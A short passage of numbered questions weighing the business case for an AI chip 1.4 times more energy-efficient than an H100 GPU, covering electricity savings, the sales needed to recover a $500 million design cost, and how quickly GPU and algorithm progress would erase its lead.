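6. What does the customer lack? With plentiful electricity, a 1.4-fold gain saves about $860 of the $3,000 that five years of electricity for an H100 costs. A customer who can't get more power could do 40 per cent more work.
7. Can the company sell enough? If the product costs as much to make and buy as a GPU, and customers hand over the whole $860 as a higher price, the company needs nearly 600,000 sales to recover a $500 million design cost.
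8. Can the next version improve as fast as GPUs? If the product stays as it is while GPU systems become 40 per cent more efficient each year, a 1.4-fold lead lasts about a year. If it can't run new algorithms either, and these improve 3-fold a year, the lead lasts about three months.
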